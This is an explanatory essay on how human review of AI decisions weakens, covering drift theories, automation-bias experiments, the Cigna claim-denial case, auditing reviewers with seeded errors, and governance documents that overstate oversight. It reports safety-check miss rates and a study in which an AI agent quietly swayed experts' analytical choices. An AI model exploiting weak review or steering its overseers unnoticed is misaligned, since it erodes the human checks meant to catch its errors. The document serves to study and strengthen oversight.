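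The benefits of an exemption usually appear sooner than the harm. A manager who exempts a category of decisions from review can show the saved hours at the next meeting. If the exemption causes one serious error every two years on average, there is about a 78% chance that none will occur during a six-month trial. When an error does occur, it may harm a customer or claimant who never knew about the exemption, and the manager may have moved to another job.

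Anthropic measured both sides of this kind of trade-off in its tests of auto mode. A fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower second check, applied to whatever the first had flagged, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Users notice a wrongful block immediately because it interrupts their work, but they may never learn about a miss. An office that counts only complaints about delay would see the drop in wrongful blocks but not the rise in misses.

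Exempting a category from review also removes the usual way of finding errors in it, because there are no longer any reviewer overrides to count. Complaints may still come in, but only from people who know something went wrong and think complaining is worth the trouble. When someone proposes widening the exemption a year later, there may be less evidence against it than there was against the original.

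### Three theories of drift

Researchers who study accidents described similar patterns long before organisations used AI to make decisions. Their cases involve a spacecraft, two helicopters and a ferry, so applying their ideas to the review of AI decisions means reasoning by analogy.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after flights for years. A presidential commission concluded that managers had broken rules to keep to the launch schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) writes that she started with the same view but gave it up 13 months into her research, when she found that the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules.

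The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA repeated the same five steps. Engineers found damage that signalled possible danger, officials acknowledged it, engineers analysed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, and a manager waived it before each remaining flight that year. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and that an exception was allowed, but the commission that investigated the Challenger accident took "waive" to mean "ignore".

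At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the time the matter reached senior officials, it had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had been dropped without anyone having to hide the problem. Cost also affected what people worried about. One manager told Vaughan that faulty parachutes took up far more of each day than eroding O-rings, because a booster whose parachute failed sank and was expensive to lose, while the O-ring erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences".

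NASA repeated the pattern before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, this time with foam that broke off during launch. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a first decision followed by success, or merely by no obvious failure, becomes a precedent. Newcomers who object learn that this is how things are done. Successful flights also helped justify cutting safety staff. If AI review works the same way, an investigator should find exemptions with complete paperwork, each approved by the right person and citing the one before. A board that receives one slide with a low override rate would be in much the same position as NASA's senior officials with their two pages.

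In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook describes "practical drift", in which what people do slowly departs from the written procedures without anyone approving the change. He partly blames it for an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 peacekeepers on board. Nearly two years of investigation identified no culprit. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* explains that drift happens because rules are general and stay the same, while daily tasks are local and keep changing. People find that they can't do the job if they follow every rule, so they develop workarounds, which become normal. This becomes dangerous when the people in charge of the rules never hear about the workarounds.

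Universal Weather's *Safety Management* quotes a definition of practical drift from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, as a difference between operational performance and "baseline" performance, meaning the performance people expected when they first put the system into use. In an office that reviews AI decisions, practical drift might mean that reviewers approve renewals in batches or read only the cases with a red flag. An investigator would find the evidence in the timing of approvals, or in what reviewers say about an ordinary day, because there would be no signed exemption.

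Stricter rules may not help. Dekker (2003) cites Snook's description of documents several inches thick, meant to guarantee that a tragedy would never recur, and argues that more procedures don't necessarily prevent the next accident. If reviewers approve cases in batches because they are short of time, telling them again to read everything doesn't give them more time.

Jens Rasmussen puts more weight on pressure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes an organisation as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to limit their effort, so everyday experiments with how to do the job tend to move the organisation towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this movement, but only while they continue.

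Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in separate parts of the business had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbours and schedules. Each was trying to work efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined. He adds that several layers of protection can make this worse, because when someone weakens one layer, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How much risk one department can safely take therefore depends on what other departments have already done, as with the insurer's claims and audit teams.

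On this view, human review should shrink fastest when the number of decisions rises or the budget falls, whether or not anyone formally approves an exemption, so an investigator would start with workloads and staffing. This theory differs from the other two mainly in what changes first. At NASA, the standard changed while people kept following the rules, whereas in Snook's account people gradually stop following rules that stay the same. Rasmussen's pressures could cause either, and a single organisation could show all three patterns in turn: a backlog, then workarounds, then a formal exemption that makes the workarounds official.

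### Easier to see after an accident

All three theories are based on disasters, and almost any organisation would look as if it had been drifting if investigators searched its records after one. Rasmussen acknowledges part of this problem, noting that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can protest by working to rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone usually did. They can also easily map the possible combinations of causes, which people had little chance of seeing when they made the decisions.

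The Challenger records show how hard the disaster would have been to predict. Vaughan found that NASA put more than 700 shuttle parts in the same category of catastrophic failure as the boosters, and the phrase "acceptable risk" also appeared in the paperwork for other components. Someone looking for normalized risks in 1985 could have found plenty of candidates besides the O-rings. Vaughan also points out that, after the loss of Columbia, people tend to overlook the mistakes NASA avoided through its post-Challenger reforms.

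One accident can also support several explanations. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines the Black Hawk shootdown using a model that attributes accidents to inadequate control over safety at each level of an organisation and its surroundings. Snook emphasises how practice moved away from procedure. The two accounts are compatible in places, but they would lead to different fixes, and one accident isn't enough evidence to show which is better.

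Two studies look partly beyond accidents. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift towards the boundary. This shows that the theory is coherent, though a model built from Rasmussen's assumptions can't show how often real organisations behave that way. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2023) compares NASA with air traffic control, chosen as a "negative case" because it mostly gets things right. Vaughan explains that air traffic control had to cope with a staffing shortage and automation. People in many offices using AI would recognise these pressures. Air traffic control's record is a good reason to doubt that drift is inevitable.

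To test these theories fairly, researchers would have to choose organisations before anything had gone wrong and track for years what share of decisions people reviewed and how many errors they caught. Until someone does that for AI review, the theories are more useful for deciding which records to examine than for predicting which exemption will cause harm.

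## Do the people who still review exercise judgement, and how can one tell?

Reviewers exercise judgement some of the time, but how often varies widely. In one recent experiment, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. In older research on mammograms, experienced doctors overruled wrong computer advice in half to two-thirds of cases. Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, which need different remedies. More time helps a hurried reviewer, for instance, but may do little for one who trusts the machine more than themselves.

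### Why reviewers let errors through

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. A caseworker makes the first kind of error by refusing a sound claim because software flagged it, and the second by overlooking a forged payslip because the software flagged nothing. Omissions may be harder to prevent, since nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to disagree. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) warns that an AI system given a narrow task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise report, and that a clinician who trusts the system probably won't find the hazard alone.

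Anchoring is part of the explanation. People who see an answer first tend to adjust too little from it, and they may not know they are doing so. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Asking reviewers whether they think for themselves is therefore a poor test.

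Vigilance declines even when there is no advice to follow. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. AI can add to this kind of work. People interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about tools that would make clinicians cross-check every area the software highlighted on a chest X-ray.

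Even rested people miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who nearly always answers "nothing there" learns to give up the search sooner. Improving an AI makes its errors rarer, so it may also lead reviewers to miss a larger share of them. When errors are rare, a reviewer can reasonably require strong evidence before overriding the AI, but still has to look for that evidence.

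A reviewer who needs four minutes to compare a claim with its supporting letters but has only one will skip some of the letters. If the same reviewer catches a larger share of errors when given fewer cases, time pressure was the problem.

Software can also make agreeing easier than disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Legal risk can add to the pressure to agree. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI system may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors who know this have a reason to agree with the system that is unrelated to the patient.

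Reviewers may also lose the skill they need over time. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the difficult cases while taking away their practice on the ordinary ones. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues reported signs of lost skill at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the drop.

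### What reviewers caught in experiments

In the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic directly measured how often reviewers caught a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

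Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanations for the fall, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

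The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but they also knew they were in a study, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic published the catch rate while announcing that automatic checks would replace most prompts, so a low rate suited its argument. It did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

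Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Claude Code users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Users often have opinions about what the agent intends to do, so rejecting a plan may only mean that they prefer another approach. Still, the rejected plans show that users do sometimes disagree with the software, so a general inability to say no is unlikely to explain the 3%.

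Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when an AI system gets worse while people are using it. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% over the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last ten, the sound and the picture came from different recordings, a further clue that something had gone wrong.

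The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors there, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing that is often recommended against automation bias. Their first answers did not get less accurate as the AI deteriorated, so in the later blocks they were giving up correct answers after seeing wrong ones. In the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the technique may not have done harm,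 but it clearly didn't prevent over-reliance. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* did find that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% made participants doubt themselves instead of the AI, since their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

Real failures are usually less abrupt than a fall to 0% within 40 cases, and doctors normally have a patient to examine as well as a recording. The participants could also replay each sound as often as they liked, which few busy clinics would allow. Still, the result is fairly close to that of older mammogram research. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports that experienced physicians in that research failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of incorrect computer advice.

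In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether it matters that advice comes from a machine. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an algorithm had. The work deserved either 8, which made the proposal too harsh, or 2, which made it too lenient.

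When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had set it, and 1.6 points if they believed an algorithm had. Adjusting for the teachers' subjects, locations and other characteristics widens the difference to 0.3 points, which is the source of the researchers' headline figure of 22%. The label therefore had a modest effect. Teachers in both groups left a good part of a three-point error in place, even though the right answers were listed in front of them.

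For marks that were too lenient, the researchers found no significant difference between the labels. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this isn't strong evidence that the label made no difference. However, a combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh marks. If the pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers would defer most when the machine is too severe on the person it judges. A marking exercise rewarded with a €0.50 charity donation can't show whether benefits officers or loan staff behave the same way.

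Reviewers also defer on questions that have no wrong answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists had to make several choices between defensible options, such as whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Unknown to them, a coin flip determined which option Claude Code would argue for in each choice.

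On the four analytical choices, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time; 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. Specialists who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

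Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly, so the specialists may have found its case persuasive. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation, whether to expand or end the programme, was smaller and not statistically significant. Working with the agent also seems to have prevented serious errors. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, though the comparison group was small. The specialists were new to farming, and Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 had started. The experiment still undermines the assumption that an expert's signature proves an independent judgement.

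Experienced and skilled reviewers can still be swayed by AI. Among the 50 specialists, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The Greek teachers with postgraduate degrees or strong technical skills deferred most clearly to harsh AI marks, although the differences between groups are uncertain. In a study of 50 mammogram readers that The Transmitter also describes, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. But people do not always defer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification before they saw advice, and they switched to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

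### Reviewers who intervene too much

In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right about nine recordings out of ten and people working with it were right about eight, so they would have done better by agreeing with it every time. Judging by the averages, a typical participant rejected one or two of the nine correct recommendations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes this as a wider problem, with physicians often dismissing accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

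When most of a system's decisions are correct, unnecessary overrides soon outnumber the errors that review could prevent. If a system makes 10,000 decisions and 200 are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error but also overturns 5% of the correct decisions fixes 200 and spoils 490. Managers could easily cause this by demanding more overrides in response to rubber-stamping.

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if it meets either of two standards: people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people without AI. Their participants fell short of the first standard while the AI was reliable and of the second once it had deteriorated. An organisation could apply the same standards to its own reviewers, but only if it counts the sound decisions they overturn as well as the errors they catch.

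### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

The best-known field case comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. It describes PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system the insurer Cigna used to check whether the test or treatment on a claim was on its list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

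Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The hurried loan reviewer in the earlier example, who spent 96 seconds on each case, would have needed 8,000 hours for the same number of claims. Former employees told the reporters that doctors approved refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

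Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is simple software for matching codes that has been in use for more than a decade and involves no AI. According to the company, the system automatically pays most of the claims it checks, and refusals make up less than 1% of all claims. Cigna also pointed out that the check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. A patient could still receive an unexpected bill.

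Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to what the doctors did. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the documents are accurate, the doctors did not judge individual cases. The refusals may still have been correct, since a claim with the wrong code may deserve refusal under the terms of the policy. Appeals would reveal few of the mistakes, because Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal. The case is strong evidence of large-scale rubber-stamping, but not of careful review decaying over time, because nothing in the reporting shows that Cigna's doctors ever read these files.

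Cigna members filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed. In such a ruling the judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so the decision did not settle how long the doctors spent on reviews or whether their sign-offs met Cigna's obligations.

### Timing reviewers and comparing their overrides

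Few organisations would have known their own equivalent of the 1.2-second figure without looking for it. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) writes that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature." *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other.

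Timing is the easiest test, because most software already records when a reviewer opens and closes a case. An investigator can have a few competent people work through typical files, note the shortest time they need to read the essential documents, and count how many real approvals took less. The full distribution is more useful than the average, because an average of two minutes could mean that everyone spends two minutes, or that reviewers spend 20 minutes on one case in ten and no time on the rest.

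A long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer exercised judgement, though a very short one can rule it out. The reviewer may have been away from the screen, or may have read the case closely and still deferred to the AI. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could take as long as they wanted, but this didn't stop them from deferring. Once reviewers know that managers track review times, they can leave cases open before clicking. Investigators can look for approvals that cluster just above the minimum time, or check whether the reviewer opened the attached documents, although reviewers can learn to open those too.

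A low override rate proves little on its own, but an investigator can learn more by comparing reviewers. Suppose an office assigns cases at random, and over 1,000 cases each, one reviewer overrides 40 and another overrides two. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, so the two must be applying different standards. The comparison doesn't show which is right, since the first may be overturning sound decisions. It also fails if the office gives difficult cases to its most experienced staff.

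Comparing override rates across categories can help show where review has weakened. If the rate for disability claims falls from 4% to 1% in a month when nobody changed the system or the mix of claims, something probably changed for the reviewers. A colleague may have left, or they may have been given a button that approves cases in batches. The comparison won't reveal a weakness that all reviewers share, such as a kind of error none of them can recognise. Override rates are also easy to manipulate, because reviewers with a target to meet can change a word in a letter and record an override. Counting only overrides that change the outcome prevents this, but reviewers can still overturn borderline cases they would otherwise have approved.

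### Checking approvals and deciding again

Many quality checks concentrate on overrides and complaints and leave approvals unexamined. To audit approvals, a capable person studies a random sample of them, examining each one properly. Similarly, the legal scholar Price proposes that experts spot-check or audit random samples over time for medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

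Return to the office with 10,000 decisions a month, and suppose its reviewers made 30 overrides, all of them correct. Auditors examine 300 of the 9,970 approvals and find five that were wrong, or 1.7%. Applied to all the approvals, that implies about 166 missed errors, so the estimated catch rate is:

30 ÷ (30 + 166) ≈ 15%

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, though. The 95% interval for the error rate among approvals runs from about 0.7% to 3.8%, which corresponds to 71 to 383 missed errors and a catch rate of 7% to 30%. The office can conclude that its reviewers miss most errors, but it would need a much larger sample to learn whether a new training course had helped.

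The auditors may share the reviewers' blind spots, especially if they can see that both the AI and a colleague approved the case. Independent re-decision avoids this by giving a second person the original material without the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's answer. It also provides an estimate of how much the AI's proposals influence reviewers. If reviewers agree with the AI in 98% of cases, while people who never see its proposals reach the same answer in 85%, the estimate is 13 percentage points. Some of that influence may be good, because the AI may be right where an unaided person would err, so someone still has to examine the disputed cases to see who was right.

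The second person must also work without the same AI system. Herdağdelen and colleagues ran their agent without assigning it a side, and it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Two analysts who both consult that agent will probably agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Deciding a case again takes as much work as deciding it the first time, so organisations tend to use small samples. Managers who want a good result can choose simple cases for the sample, or record disagreements as matters of opinion. Both would be harder if an outsider drew the sample and a rule for settling disagreements were written beforehand.

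### Planting errors in the queue

Seeded errors have a great advantage over the other tests because the tester already knows the right answer. Airports have used them for more than 20 years in a system called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine shows that the threat was artificial and records a hit. If the screener lets the bag through, the machine shows that the screener missed it. Screeners work at their normal speed without knowing in advance which bags contain a test. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command was a one-off test of the same kind.

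An office could test its reviewers by preparing complete but invented cases, or by changing the AI's proposal on real ones. A benefits office might take a claim that plainly qualifies and show the reviewer a proposal to refuse it. The software must hold these cases back so that no refusal goes out if the reviewer agrees, and real claimants shouldn't wait longer because of a test. The office should also mix in sound proposals with known answers, to identify reviewers who reject everything.

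Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 100 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 30%, and the simplest calculation of its uncertainty is:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.09

This gives a 95% interval of 21% to 39%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 22% to 40%. The table shows Wilson intervals for other numbers of seeded errors.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
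|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 30% | 26% to 35% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

With 100 seeded errors, a manager can reject the claim that reviewers catch most mistakes. But if ten reviewers each saw ten of the errors, the results are too few to judge any one person. Someone who caught three could have a true catch rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, so it would be unfair to discipline them for that result. The confidence intervals also depend on the 100 results being independent, and they should be wider if a few reviewers saw most of the cases.

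A larger sample can't correct for seeded errors that differ from real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 45%, but if nine in ten of the system's real errors are subtle, reviewers catch only 17% of real errors. The best errors to seed are therefore ones the system has actually made, although these leave out any kind that nobody has noticed yet. Airports have a similar problem because their software can insert only the threats in its library.

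Testing may also change how reviewers behave. Adding 100 seeded errors to a month with 10,000 decisions and 200 real errors raises the share of wrong cases from 2% to about 3%. Reviewers who see errors more often, and are told about each one they missed, may start looking harder. This helps while the seeding continues, but the catch rate could fall again when it stops. If an office tests its reviewers for one week before an inspection, the result will probably overstate their usual catch rate.

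Reviewers can game the test if they learn to recognise the planted cases. An invented claimant with no earlier correspondence stands out, as does a case that every reviewer receives in the same week. Managers can game the test more easily, by planting obvious errors. An auditor should ask to see the planted cases as well as the score, and check how many of them resemble errors that reviewers have missed before.

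## Why do the documents go on claiming full review?

Organisations often go on claiming full review because one team maintains the document and another changes the software, so the document can become inaccurate without anyone lying. Outsiders who might object, such as regulators and customers, usually see only the document.

### The life of a governance document

Imagine a bank that starts using AI to decide 10,000 refund requests a month for disputed card payments. Before the launch, the project team writes a document for the committee that must approve the system. The committee wants to know who checks the AI's decisions, so the team writes that a case handler reviews every decision before it takes effect, which is true at the time of approval.

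After the launch, the project team breaks up. The compliance team takes over the document and rereads it every January, while the operations team takes over the routing rule. In June, as a queue builds up, the operations team stops sending handlers requests under £100, which exempts 1,500 a month from review. In October it raises the limit to £500 and exempts another 3,000 a month. Handlers now review only 55% of requests, although stated coverage is still 100%.

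In January, a compliance officer opens the document, replaces the name of a manager who has left, checks the references to legislation and asks the head of refunds whether the process has changed. The head of refunds thinks of the handlers, who still use the same screen and checklist, and says no. The officer signs and re-dates the document. Readers may assume that somebody confirmed the 100% review figure that month, but the officer confirmed only that nobody had reported a change.

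The bank probably has change control, a procedure for deciding which changes need fresh approval. A typical form has boxes for a new model, a new purpose, a new supplier or a new kind of personal data. Raising a limit from £100 to £500 fits none of them. Leaving out settings makes sense because software has hundreds of them, and a committee that had to approve every adjustment would do little else. But a few settings determine how many decisions a person sees, and the form has no separate box for those.

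The approved document may not mention the limit either, in which case someone changing the limit can't find the text to correct by searching for the old figure. By this time, other staff have probably copied the promise into the annual report, the website and replies to customers' questionnaires, so correcting the original would still leave several false copies.

In *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 essay, Erpenbach argues that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its role changes. For example, a tool approved for summarising documents may end up ranking them. Erpenbach advises boards to consider reopening an approval after a major model update, a change of provider or a new connection to other software. The bank's new limit is none of these, so it would not prompt the board to reopen the approval. The compliance officer would be more likely to notice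 it by following another of Erpenbach's suggestions and asking what the system is now doing, instead of whether anything has changed. The essay includes no data on how often approvals go out of date.

Some changes are made outside the organisation, by the company that provides the AI model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that providers can alter a model's instructions, filters or routing without announcing the change, giving the model a new version number or retesting the system. Like installing a new model, such an update can let more cases skip review, but the customer may not know that anything has changed.

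Documents can fall out of date even in an organisation that knows why they matter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, is an example, though its case does not involve human review. FedScoop's *OIG dings GAO over documentation of evolving IT modernization strategy* (2026) reports that GAO's five-year plan to modernise its computer systems turned into open-ended work, and that GAO's own inspector general found the office had not clearly documented the shift.

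### Wordings that stay true while coverage falls

The bank's original promise became false in June. A more careful writer could have chosen words that would still be true.

The statement "All decisions in scope are reviewed" can stay true while review shrinks, because each exemption reduces the number of reviewed decisions and the number in scope by the same amount. Coverage is now measured as a percentage of the decisions the bank has chosen to review, rather than of all decisions. The bank's handlers review all 5,500 requests in scope, so the figure is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the bank exempted all but one request a month.

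In the claim "a human makes the final decision", "makes" can mean anything from studying a case for an hour to clicking a button. At Cigna, a doctor signed every refusal, in an average of 1.2 seconds. "Decision" can also refer to only some decisions, as in DWP's statements about payment decisions, and software can influence the outcome before the "final" stage. The US Social Security Administration has a model that picks out disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly. Staff still make the decision, but *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) notes that software that determines which cases get a quick decision and which get scrutiny has already influenced the outcome.

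"Human oversight is in place" doesn't specify what share of decisions people review or what the reviewers do. It would be true if one manager looked at a chart every month. An entry from the US Department of Veterans Affairs became less specific in this way. In 2024, the department compared a system called Nediser to a junior radiologist whose draft reports a senior radiologist reviews. In 2025, it wrote instead that the system "always requires human in the loop". The new wording no longer identifies the person or the task, though it sounds stricter. Das and colleagues found no stated change to the system.

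Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend tracking review times, seeded errors and overrides. With figures like these, the bank could replace each vague statement with one that an outsider could check against its records:

| Usual wording | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| All decisions in scope are reviewed | In November the system decided 10,000 requests. Handlers reviewed 5,500 before the decision took effect. The other 4,500, all under £500, took effect without review. |
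| A human makes the final decision | Handlers see the customer's full file and can change any proposal. In November they spent a median of four minutes on each request and changed 110 of 5,500 proposals. |
| Human oversight is in place | The duty manager can stop all automatic refunds and last did so on 3 March. In September's test, handlers caught 30 of 100 seeded errors. |

The bank may not want to tell fraudsters that requests under £500 skip review. It could still publish the 55% figure without giving the limit. The new versions also go out of date faster than the old ones, which helps because anyone who reads November's figures the following summer can see they are old.

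### What happens when someone checks the registers

Many governments publish a register or inventory of the AI systems they use, with some account of how they control them. Researchers and auditors have compared several of these lists with other evidence. They mostly checked whether systems were listed and entries were complete, rather than whether a person really reviewed the decisions, so their results are evidence about how reliable governance documents are in general.

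In a 2024 investigation, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They named 433, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). This gap is less serious than it looks, because 167 of the systems were still experimental and not every AI system has to be in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The organisations reported the systems themselves, so the true number could be higher than 433.

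Registers can also have empty fields. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, examined a German federal register with a field for data protection impact assessments, which study the risks to people's personal data. The field was blank for every system they analysed. They also couldn't tell from outside whether an agency had to update its entry after substantially changing a system. However, they cite Dutch research by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that filling in the form, which she called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", made civil servants think about whether a system was justified and how to manage its risks.

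The most detailed evidence on how such records change comes from the United States. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency AI inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022. Das and colleagues later compared the federal inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. The entries had no permanent identification numbers, so the researchers matched them by title and description and checked uncertain pairs by hand. They could follow 1,332 uses of AI from 2024 to 2025.

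In 2024, agencies had to state whether a system could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were "no". The government dropped the question from the 2025 form. Readers of the latest inventory therefore can't tell whether those answers still hold, though no agency withdrew one.

Agencies also moved some systems out of the category with the most reporting questions. Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 228 became "high-impact" in 2025 and 44 (16%) did not. Agencies no longer had to report on training, monitoring or appeals for those 44. They had to justify the change for only 16 of them, and they gave no reason for 18 of the other 28. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the category that required a justification. One of them, a commercial search service called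 LexisNexis Accurint, had the same description of its outputs in both years.

Some of these reclassifications may have been correct, since the definition had changed slightly and an agency may have been too cautious in 2024. The Department of Veterans Affairs also filled in many of its missing answers after a deadline in April 2026. Das and colleagues read records and did not observe anyone at work, so they can't show that human review declined. They do show that a reader can infer little from a missing answer, because the government may have removed the question, or the agency may have reclassified the system, left the space blank or changed its practice.

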